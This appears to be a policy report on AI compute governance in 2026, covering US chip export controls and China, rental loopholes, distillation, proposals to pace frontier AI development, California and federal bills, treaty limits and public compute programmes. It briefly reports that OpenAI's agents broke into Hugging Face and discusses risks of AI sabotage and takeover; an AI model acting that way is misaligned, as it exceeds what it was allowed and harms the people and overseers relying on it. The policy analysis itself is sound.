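Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). NVIDIA had campaigned against the framework. The bureau now agreed with the industry that the rule would have stifled American innovation. In a statement quoted by the research firm Kharon, it also said the rule had offended dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

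The same day, the bureau issued guidance aimed mainly at China. The bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere violates US export controls, described the penalties for letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and explained how to spot diversion (Snyder, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*).

The formal repeal came another eighteen months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule removes the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, and sets no national quotas. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship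 to their own sites in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

These were the main US rules at the start of December 2026:

| Buyer or use | Rule for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia | No licence for ordinary sales |
| Countries under older controls, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
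| China and Macau, chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| China and Macau, faster chips | Presumption of denial |
| Any data centre renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence, case-by-case review |

Under a published quota, unlike case-by-case review, a buyer can work out in advance how much it may buy. Case-by-case review is more flexible but easier to influence. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve sales to China faster.

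### Sales to China

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, to keep the chips from China's armed forces and intelligence services. It tightened the rules in 2023, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

President Trump partly reversed this policy. On 8 December 2025 he announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

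A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the bureau seems to have set the limits just above it. The GB300, the chip in the reference campus, has a TPP of at least 40,000, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

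The exporter must also show that:

- sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers
- total shipments of the chip to China, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of those to US customers since the chip's launch
- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment

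The volume limit for China is half of what a company has sold in the United States, so it protects the American lead in the H200 without fixing how much compute China may have. A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could apply to sell 500,000 in China, ten times what the Diffusion Framework would have allowed Portugal over three years.

The US government also takes a share of the revenue. The eased policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. The government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The chips are probably routed this way because the US Constitution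 forbids taxes on exports.

Few H200 chips reached China for most of 2026. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies held approvals but deliveries were still negligible.

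By then the obstacle was largely on the Chinese side. Beijing issues its own import licences case by case, and it did not let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent until August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

NVIDIA's sales of licensed chips to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the quarter's sales would be about 80,000 H200s. A 25% tariff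 on the full price would have raised $600 million.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Checks on chip location would not have detected these rentals, because a rented chip stays at its declared site.

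The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or four racks of GB300s. At 35% utilisation, a customer just under the limit would need more than 14 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the limit rules out most serious training.

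Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule addresses some obvious loopholes. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site. An owner who buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

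The rule still has two weaknesses. A customer could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unrelated operators, none of which can see what the others provide. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. An operator applying that exemption has to know what its customer is running, which is hard if the customer wants to hide it.

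### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but they could still serve foreign users through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

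China's Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance until the ministry publishes a final one. The draft mainly covers knowledge and models, which are much harder to stop at a border than the hardware that American rules mostly control.

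### What the controls have achieved

The best estimates of China's computing power are already old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. The data covered only 10–20% of the global total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their machines, so the true share could be noticeably different.

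Smuggling is even harder to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their median estimate of 140,000 is nearly three times the Diffusion Framework's quota for a capped country. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

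Chinese factories are a legal source of chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei's best model then had about four-fifths of the H100's rated speed, so the total would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, or 15% of the reference campus. Output has probably grown since, and James describes Chinese-made chips as dominating the home market by August 2026. The strongest competitor is largely absent from that market, however, so their lead is weak evidence of how good or plentiful the chips are.

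These figures suggest that the controls kept China well short of the compute it would otherwise have bought, and that smuggling and rental made up part of the difference. Nobody knows how large that part is, because there is no reliable total for rented capacity.

Distillation is another way around chip limits. A Chinese developer trains its model on the answers of a parent model that was already trained on American chips, and generating enough answers takes far less compute than training the parent did. No export licence covers this, because the customer buys text, not computing power. The Diffusion Framework did not restrict this access, so that users everywhere could benefit from American models.

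In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026) that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if the official is right, chip controls still have some effect, because developers need chips to train distilled models and serve their users.

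### Whether to sell

Supporters of tight controls argue mainly that the fewer chips China can buy, the less computing power it has to design weapons, run cyberattacks or train a rival to the best American models. They add that factories to make replacements take years to build. Supporters of sales argue that controls leave a huge market to Chinese chipmakers, who can use the revenue to improve their chips. NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", and Kessler argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

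Events in 2026 count against the argument for selling chips to China. If Chinese companies were switching to domestic chips only because they couldn't get better ones, permission to buy the H200 should have slowed the switch, but the Chinese government held back imports for months. Opponents of the controls can reply that China had already learned from four years of restrictions not to rely on American supply, and that permission the US government could withdraw at any time would not change that. This is plausible, but it supports the case against the 2022 decisions more than the case for selling chips now.

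NVIDIA would give up nearly $10 billion a year in licensed sales, based on its one large quarter of such sales. But while factory capacity is scarce, it can sell much of the same production elsewhere, so its real loss would be smaller.

The case for tight export controls depends heavily on how soon the most important advances in AI will come. Withholding chips reduces China's computing power this year, whereas any benefit from keeping Chinese developers on American hardware would build up over a decade or more. People who expect AI to transform military power within a few years therefore have good reason to prefer tight controls, even if they accept that the controls will eventually produce a stronger Chinese chip industry.

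## Limits on how developers use their compute

Export licences don't limit buyers inside the United States, where a developer with enough money can buy as many chips as it likes and decide what to run on them. The threshold laws in Europe, California and New York don't set a maximum either.

During 2026, proposals for a maximum moved from research papers into draft laws. Most aim to "pace" AI, or delay when developers build systems of a given capability, though the word still has no agreed meaning. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless somebody works out a sound mechanism now, politicians will later turn to a flawed one.

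### Four designs

A government could cap the compute a company owns, cap the compute used in any one training run, require companies to reserve a minimum share of their compute for specified uses, or charge them for uses it wants to discourage.

| Design | What the regulator measures | Who checks | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute owned | Chips, weighted by speed | Inspectors with sales records or a chip registry | Rent chips, or hold them through another company |
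| Cap on one training run | Total FLOP | Auditors, starting from the developer's own count | Better algorithms, distillation, more compute at inference |
| Minimum share for stated uses | Chip-hours by purpose | Auditors inside the company | Relabel research, or pass it to an outside firm |
| Tax or tradable permit | Chip-hours or FLOP spent on the priced use | A tax authority or permit registry | Relabel research, or move it abroad |

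A cap on how many chips a company owns is the easiest limit to inspect, but ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. The cap would bind Amazon and Microsoft but leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to rent from them. Counting rented chips would cover them too, but the cap would then restrict serving customers as much as training.

A cap on single training runs restricts the step that produces a new model but not experiments, which use most research compute. A developer could keep every run just under the cap and use the rest of its compute to develop better algorithms, so that the next run of the same size produces a stronger model.

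An allocation floor, which sets a minimum share of compute that a company must use for customers, limits research as a whole because the company can't train models on those chips. But the limit loosens as the company's total compute grows. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years. At that pace, a company that cut research to a tenth of its former share would regain its old amount of research compute in about 20 months.

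A tax would let companies decide how much research to do, and some might pay it rather than cut back. Suppose running a chip costs $3 an hour and a tax doubles that price for research. A developer using half of the 1 GW reference campus for research would owe about $5.5 billion a year in tax, which it might accept if it expected the next model to earn more. Tradable permits would fix the total amount of research, but the company with the most ambitious plans could buy most of them. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed taxes and subsidies as possible tools but did not design either.

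### A floor for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, sets out a detailed allocation floor in its August paper. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research.

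The group is confident that strict limits should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and some members would start them now. In August, members' median forecasts for when AI will reach that point ranged from 2027 to 2030.

To protect the customer share, developers would be barred from training on data from their customers' use of a model and from buying AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, an outside firm could rent the model, use it to produce and grade training data, and sell the results back to the developer, which would count all that compute as customer service.

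The safety share depends on a rule that developers publish, by default, the results and code of everything they run on this compute. They could withhold some kinds of code approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any advance in capabilities was still published. A company that used the safety share for ordinary research would therefore be paying for work that also benefits its competitors.

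This rule may lead developers to keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their newest models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities work instead, and raising it to 25% once the rule works.

Auditors would have extensive access inside each company, much like that of trusted employees. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that, and that the company did not train on banned data. The group thinks that harsh penalties and protections for whistleblowers might be enough without auditors, but prefers to have auditors as well.

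On the reference campus, the shares would come to:

| Use | Share | GB300 chips | Power supply (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 70% | 292,000 | 700 |
| Published safety research | 25% | 104,000 | 250 |
| Capabilities | 5% | 21,000 | 50 |

The capabilities share is still large. At 35% utilisation, its 21,000 chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 64 days, enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But a developer that used the whole share for one run would have no compute left for experiments. If final training used a quarter of the share, the same run would take more than eight months. The safety share could perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer would gain a lot by passing off capabilities research as safety work.

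To model the effect on timelines, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would yield findings that advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them. It finds that keeping the share constant gains most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. The group would prefer to gain that time later, when the systems are more dangerous and could also do more of the safety research.

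In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a rough estimate that a looser limit, a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period in which AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing rate. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

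Developers could take the extra safety compute from capabilities research or from serving customers, and the first option isn't obviously better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. The more customers stand to gain from the finished technology, the stronger the case for taking the compute from them.

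In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. This counts against requiring that at least 70% of compute go to customers. But the result depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, so it is better evidence that the question is open than that the 70% floor is wrong.

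### Limits on which models may do research

As an alternative to rationing compute, the AI Futures Project suggests letting developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Developers could still sell newer models to the public, so customers would have them before the company's own researchers did.

Compared with the compute shares, this rule would slow progress less at first and more later. The faster models improve, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one. The rule therefore has the most effect in the fast scenarios that worry its supporters, and little effect if progress is slow, so people who doubt those scenarios have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when a model capable of sabotage could help to train its successor. To enforce it, auditors would have to judge whether a given piece of AI work counts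 as AI research.

A shorter version of this rule became the best-known proposal of the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

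Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this period.

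Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, and doesn't ask for a cap on research compute. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks a compute cap is more promising.

Anthropic has taken several steps on its own. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, in what it calls an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work and quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial".

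In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland's post of 1 December. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the delayed run can use what its researchers learn.

The waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long they would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

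| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence. They also assume that companies comply with the wait throughout, and Lifland calls his own assumptions for the longer wait generous. Gould and Bostock say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Even the longer wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

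Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, so waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days. This is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow AI development, but two weeks may still be useful for testing whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research.

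### A ceiling on risk

Compute and model age are only proxies for danger, so the AI Futures Project would eventually regulate danger directly. Approved assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly limit on that risk. A company could then move faster by using safer methods.

In its example, AI goes from automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without losing the lead over China. It converts the 40% into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which would produce a total risk of 40% in 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the process to 30 months, each company's limit would have to be below 0.6% a month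 to keep the total at 40%.

No assessor can yet measure such a risk to within a few percentage points, let alone tenths of a point. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low numbers, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a fixed share of compute is cruder, but violations are easier to prove.

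### Bills in California and Congress

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the most specific bill so far, California's SB 27, on 7 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill combines a cap on the share of compute used for frontier research with a waiting period for new models. Both would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

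The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits or require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

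Lifland and colleagues advised one of the sponsors of the bill and want the bill to pass, but they identify a serious loophole. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, and a new model of that size may already outperform the older, larger ones that a company would otherwise have to use. The 5% share of the reference campus could train a model of that size in just over six days. Companies might also escape the cap by doing their research on small models.

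Developers could also count their operations using whichever method makes research look smallest. Independent verification of their reports would begin only in October 2028, a year and a half after the cap. Until then, the cap would depend largely on the developers' own figures.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on all advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

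The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no compute figure. The first test is whether the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could do so after easy modification. The second is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but a developer can't check whether a system meets it before training starts. The first test may also cover models already on sale, depending on how "broad range" is interpreted.

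### Treaty limits on clusters and training runs

A treaty needs limits that one country can check in another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size anywhere in the world. It would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide record of who holds them, and legal controls on their production and sale. The researchers compare their scheme to a tax system, which sets rules, withholds some money in advance and audits people afterwards. Ansari rates most of the limits built into chips as years from use.

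Regulatory proposals often cite limits of 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster at the first limit would hold 40,000 GB300 chips and draw about 96 MW, a tenth of the reference campus. At 35% utilisation, it would pass the second limit in a little over three days. The cluster limit therefore does almost nothing to enforce the limit on runs, and inspectors would still have to know what each legal cluster was computing. To make a run of 10^25 FLOP impossible within a year, a treaty would have to limit clusters to about 360 of these chips, or five racks, and clusters that small would be much harder to find.

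The AI Futures Project published its own international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would make all AI research public and alter data centres so that they could run only finished models. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the others.

A long treaty also creates a danger, because chips would accumulate while the limits were in force, and a country that left could switch them all to research at once. If a campus had been limited to using 5% of its compute for research, this switch would increase its research compute twentyfold in a day.

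### Objections and replies

Most opponents first argue that if American developers slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would also tighten controls on China and supports the Chip Security Act.

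How much the American compute advantage helps depends on the cap. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, a 5% cap would leave American developers 0.45 units for capabilities research, slightly less than China would have if it used half of its unit. A 15% cap would leave them 1.35 units, nearly three times as much as China. The argument from the compute advantage therefore works for a moderate cap or a short pause, but not for the many years that Lifland considers necessary, which is why he wants an international agreement.

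**Algorithmic progress** weakens any fixed FLOP limit, so it is a stronger objection to caps on training runs than to allocation floors. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier results with less compute, but the panel would always be reacting to models that already exist. An allocation floor reduces the experiments that lead to better algorithms, although researchers can still have good ideas with few chips.

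Pachocki's proposal would avoid the problem by limiting perplexity, a measure closely tied to pretraining loss, instead of FLOP. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports this as one part of a system but points out that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have worse perplexity on ordinary text.

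Others fear that limits would protect incumbents. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that California's new bills restrict only the frontier companies and would leave them worse off. That answers the worry about compliance costs, since a start-up well below $1 billion in research spending would escape SB 27's cap. But capping companies at the same percentage also preserves their existing ranking. If the cap applies to both, a company with ten times its rival's compute can use ten times as much for research, and the rival can't catch up by devoting a larger share of its compute to research. Free permits based on past use would have the same effect.

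The legal authority to limit how developers use their compute is unsettled. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing now with little preparation, but acknowledges that an agency able to compel audits may need an act of Congress. Amodei notes that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support.

States can act sooner, but Congress could overrule them. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but if Congress passed it as written, it could block much of SB 27. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

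**Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research** is the hardest problem for an allocation floor, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The publication rule avoids the need for this distinction. The longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead counts any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research. Companies would log every job, and each report would include descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects so that outsiders could judge whether companies had labelled their work honestly.

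Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could actually use 21%, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless. Under the August proposal's 5% allowance, the same error would more than double the compute available for capabilities.

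## Public compute and priority access in a shortage

Caps and allocation floors restrict compute that developers already have. Governments also supply public compute, which is capacity they own, fund or subsidise and give out by their own rules. Most of it goes to researchers and small companies that could not otherwise afford it. In a shortage, governments can also put some buyers ahead of others.

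Supporters mainly want to keep universities and small firms in the field. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

### How governments provide compute

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, divide public compute into four families:

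| Family | How it works | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | Large supercomputers serve many kinds of science | US Department of Energy laboratories | Money may be spread too thinly |
| Public machines for AI | Governments fund clusters of AI chips and specialist support | UK AI Research Resource | May entrench dominant suppliers |
| Decentralised provision | Public money supports networks of smaller sites | China's city-owned data centres | Untested with very large investments |
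| Market-based provision | Users get vouchers or subsidies for commercial compute | India's compute vouchers | May simply subsidise incumbents |

A government that owns a machine controls who uses it. OLCF (2026), the Tennessee facility that runs the Frontier supercomputer, reports that one researcher in California received 470,000 node-hours on it for 2026. A node-hour is one hour on one of the computers that make up Frontier. The programme that awarded this time reserves 10% of its hours for scientists within ten years of their doctorate.

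Owning machines is slow, however, and the hardware ages. Buying computing time from cloud companies is quicker. The UK's *Cloud access call* (2026) opened on 17 July and closed a week later, with projects due to be set up in August. It offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits each, for about 20 projects, or roughly £8 million at most. If too many companies applied, officials would filter the applications and hold a ballot.

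Governments can also invest in the companies that use the compute. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes a state fund whose start-ups can receive up to 1 million chip-hours on the university's supercomputer. According to Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets*, assessors consider a company's strategic relevance to the UK, route to growth, technical quality and compute needs. Where the state holds equity, taxpayers share in the profits if the company succeeds. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that such arrangements were still rare.

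### An application to the US programme

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It connects researchers with public supercomputers and with services that companies donate.

A university team can use NAIRR Pilot machines to train a scientific model only if everyone on the team works through an eligible organisation based in the United States, the project involves AI, and the team makes its results openly available (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. A team without test results can first ask for a small start-up allocation, which reviewers decide on within two weeks.

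The full proposal is at most three pages long, and about one page of it is calculations. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) give an example they rate as excellent in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The team had found that one training run took about 500 hours on an A100, the NVIDIA chip before the H100, and it planned 200 runs. It asked for 50,000 hours on NVIDIA chips and 25,000 on another type of accelerator. In a weaker example, a team asked for 18,000 node-hours (72,000 chip-hours) but cited earlier experiments of only 500 to 2,000 chip-hours and didn't explain how it had scaled them up to the amount requested.

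At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They consider:

- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness to start
- technical feasibility
- need for the resources
- the team's experience
- the estimate of compute

A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and may change the amount of compute or the machine requested. The team gets a decision within three months of applying and waits another one to three weeks for access. It has up to a year to use its hours, and must file short progress reports and a final report. It receives no money for salaries.

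Slightly more than half of applicants seem to succeed. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. That suggests a success rate of up to 58%, although the true rate could be higher if many requests were still under review. The first round seems to have been more selective. It drew more than 150 submissions, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (Antypas, 2024), and NSF's first announcement named 35 projects, according to *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center* (Dillon, 2024).

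An approved project may still receive little compute. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 A100 hours provide about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the 1 GW reference campus would perform in under a minute.

### How the British programme chooses

The UK's AI Research Resource makes larger awards and selects projects partly at random. Its *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. That is enough for 160 projects at the minimum award or five at the maximum.

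Each applicant scores up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the deadline has their own proposal rejected. The organisers divide reviewers into pools so that applicants can't improve their own ranking by marking competitors down. They then sort proposals into three tiers and allocate hours to the top tier first, drawing lots where necessary. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again by lot if needed. This saves the cost of outside reviewers, and drawing lots avoids ranking proposals whose scores are too close to separate reliably, but applicants have to judge work that competes with their own.

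Companies must also cover part of their project costs. For industrial research, donated compute can cover at most 70% of those costs for a small firm, so a firm that receives £700,000 worth must put in at least £300,000 itself. The limit falls to 45% for work closer to a finished product.

Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as H100s. At 35% utilisation, the largest award would provide 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and all 8 million hours together would provide about 10^25. The whole call would therefore provide enough compute to train just one model at the European threshold for systemic risk.

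### Capacity beside the reference campus

The European Union has gone further towards large sites. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI factories, which combine public supercomputers with support for companies. It also plans up to five gigafactories, run with private partners, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Researchers across the bloc get half of the time on the EU's shared supercomputers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and member states control the rest.

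Private companies supply most of the chips in India's programme, and the government pays part of the rent, which brought the average price down to about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour in 2025. Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40–50% for AI start-ups and researchers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, although the terms vary by city and may have changed.

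| Programme | Chips | Share of the reference campus | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | 1,360 H100-class chips on five machines, plus older ones | 0.13% | $35 million over five years for the operations centre alone |
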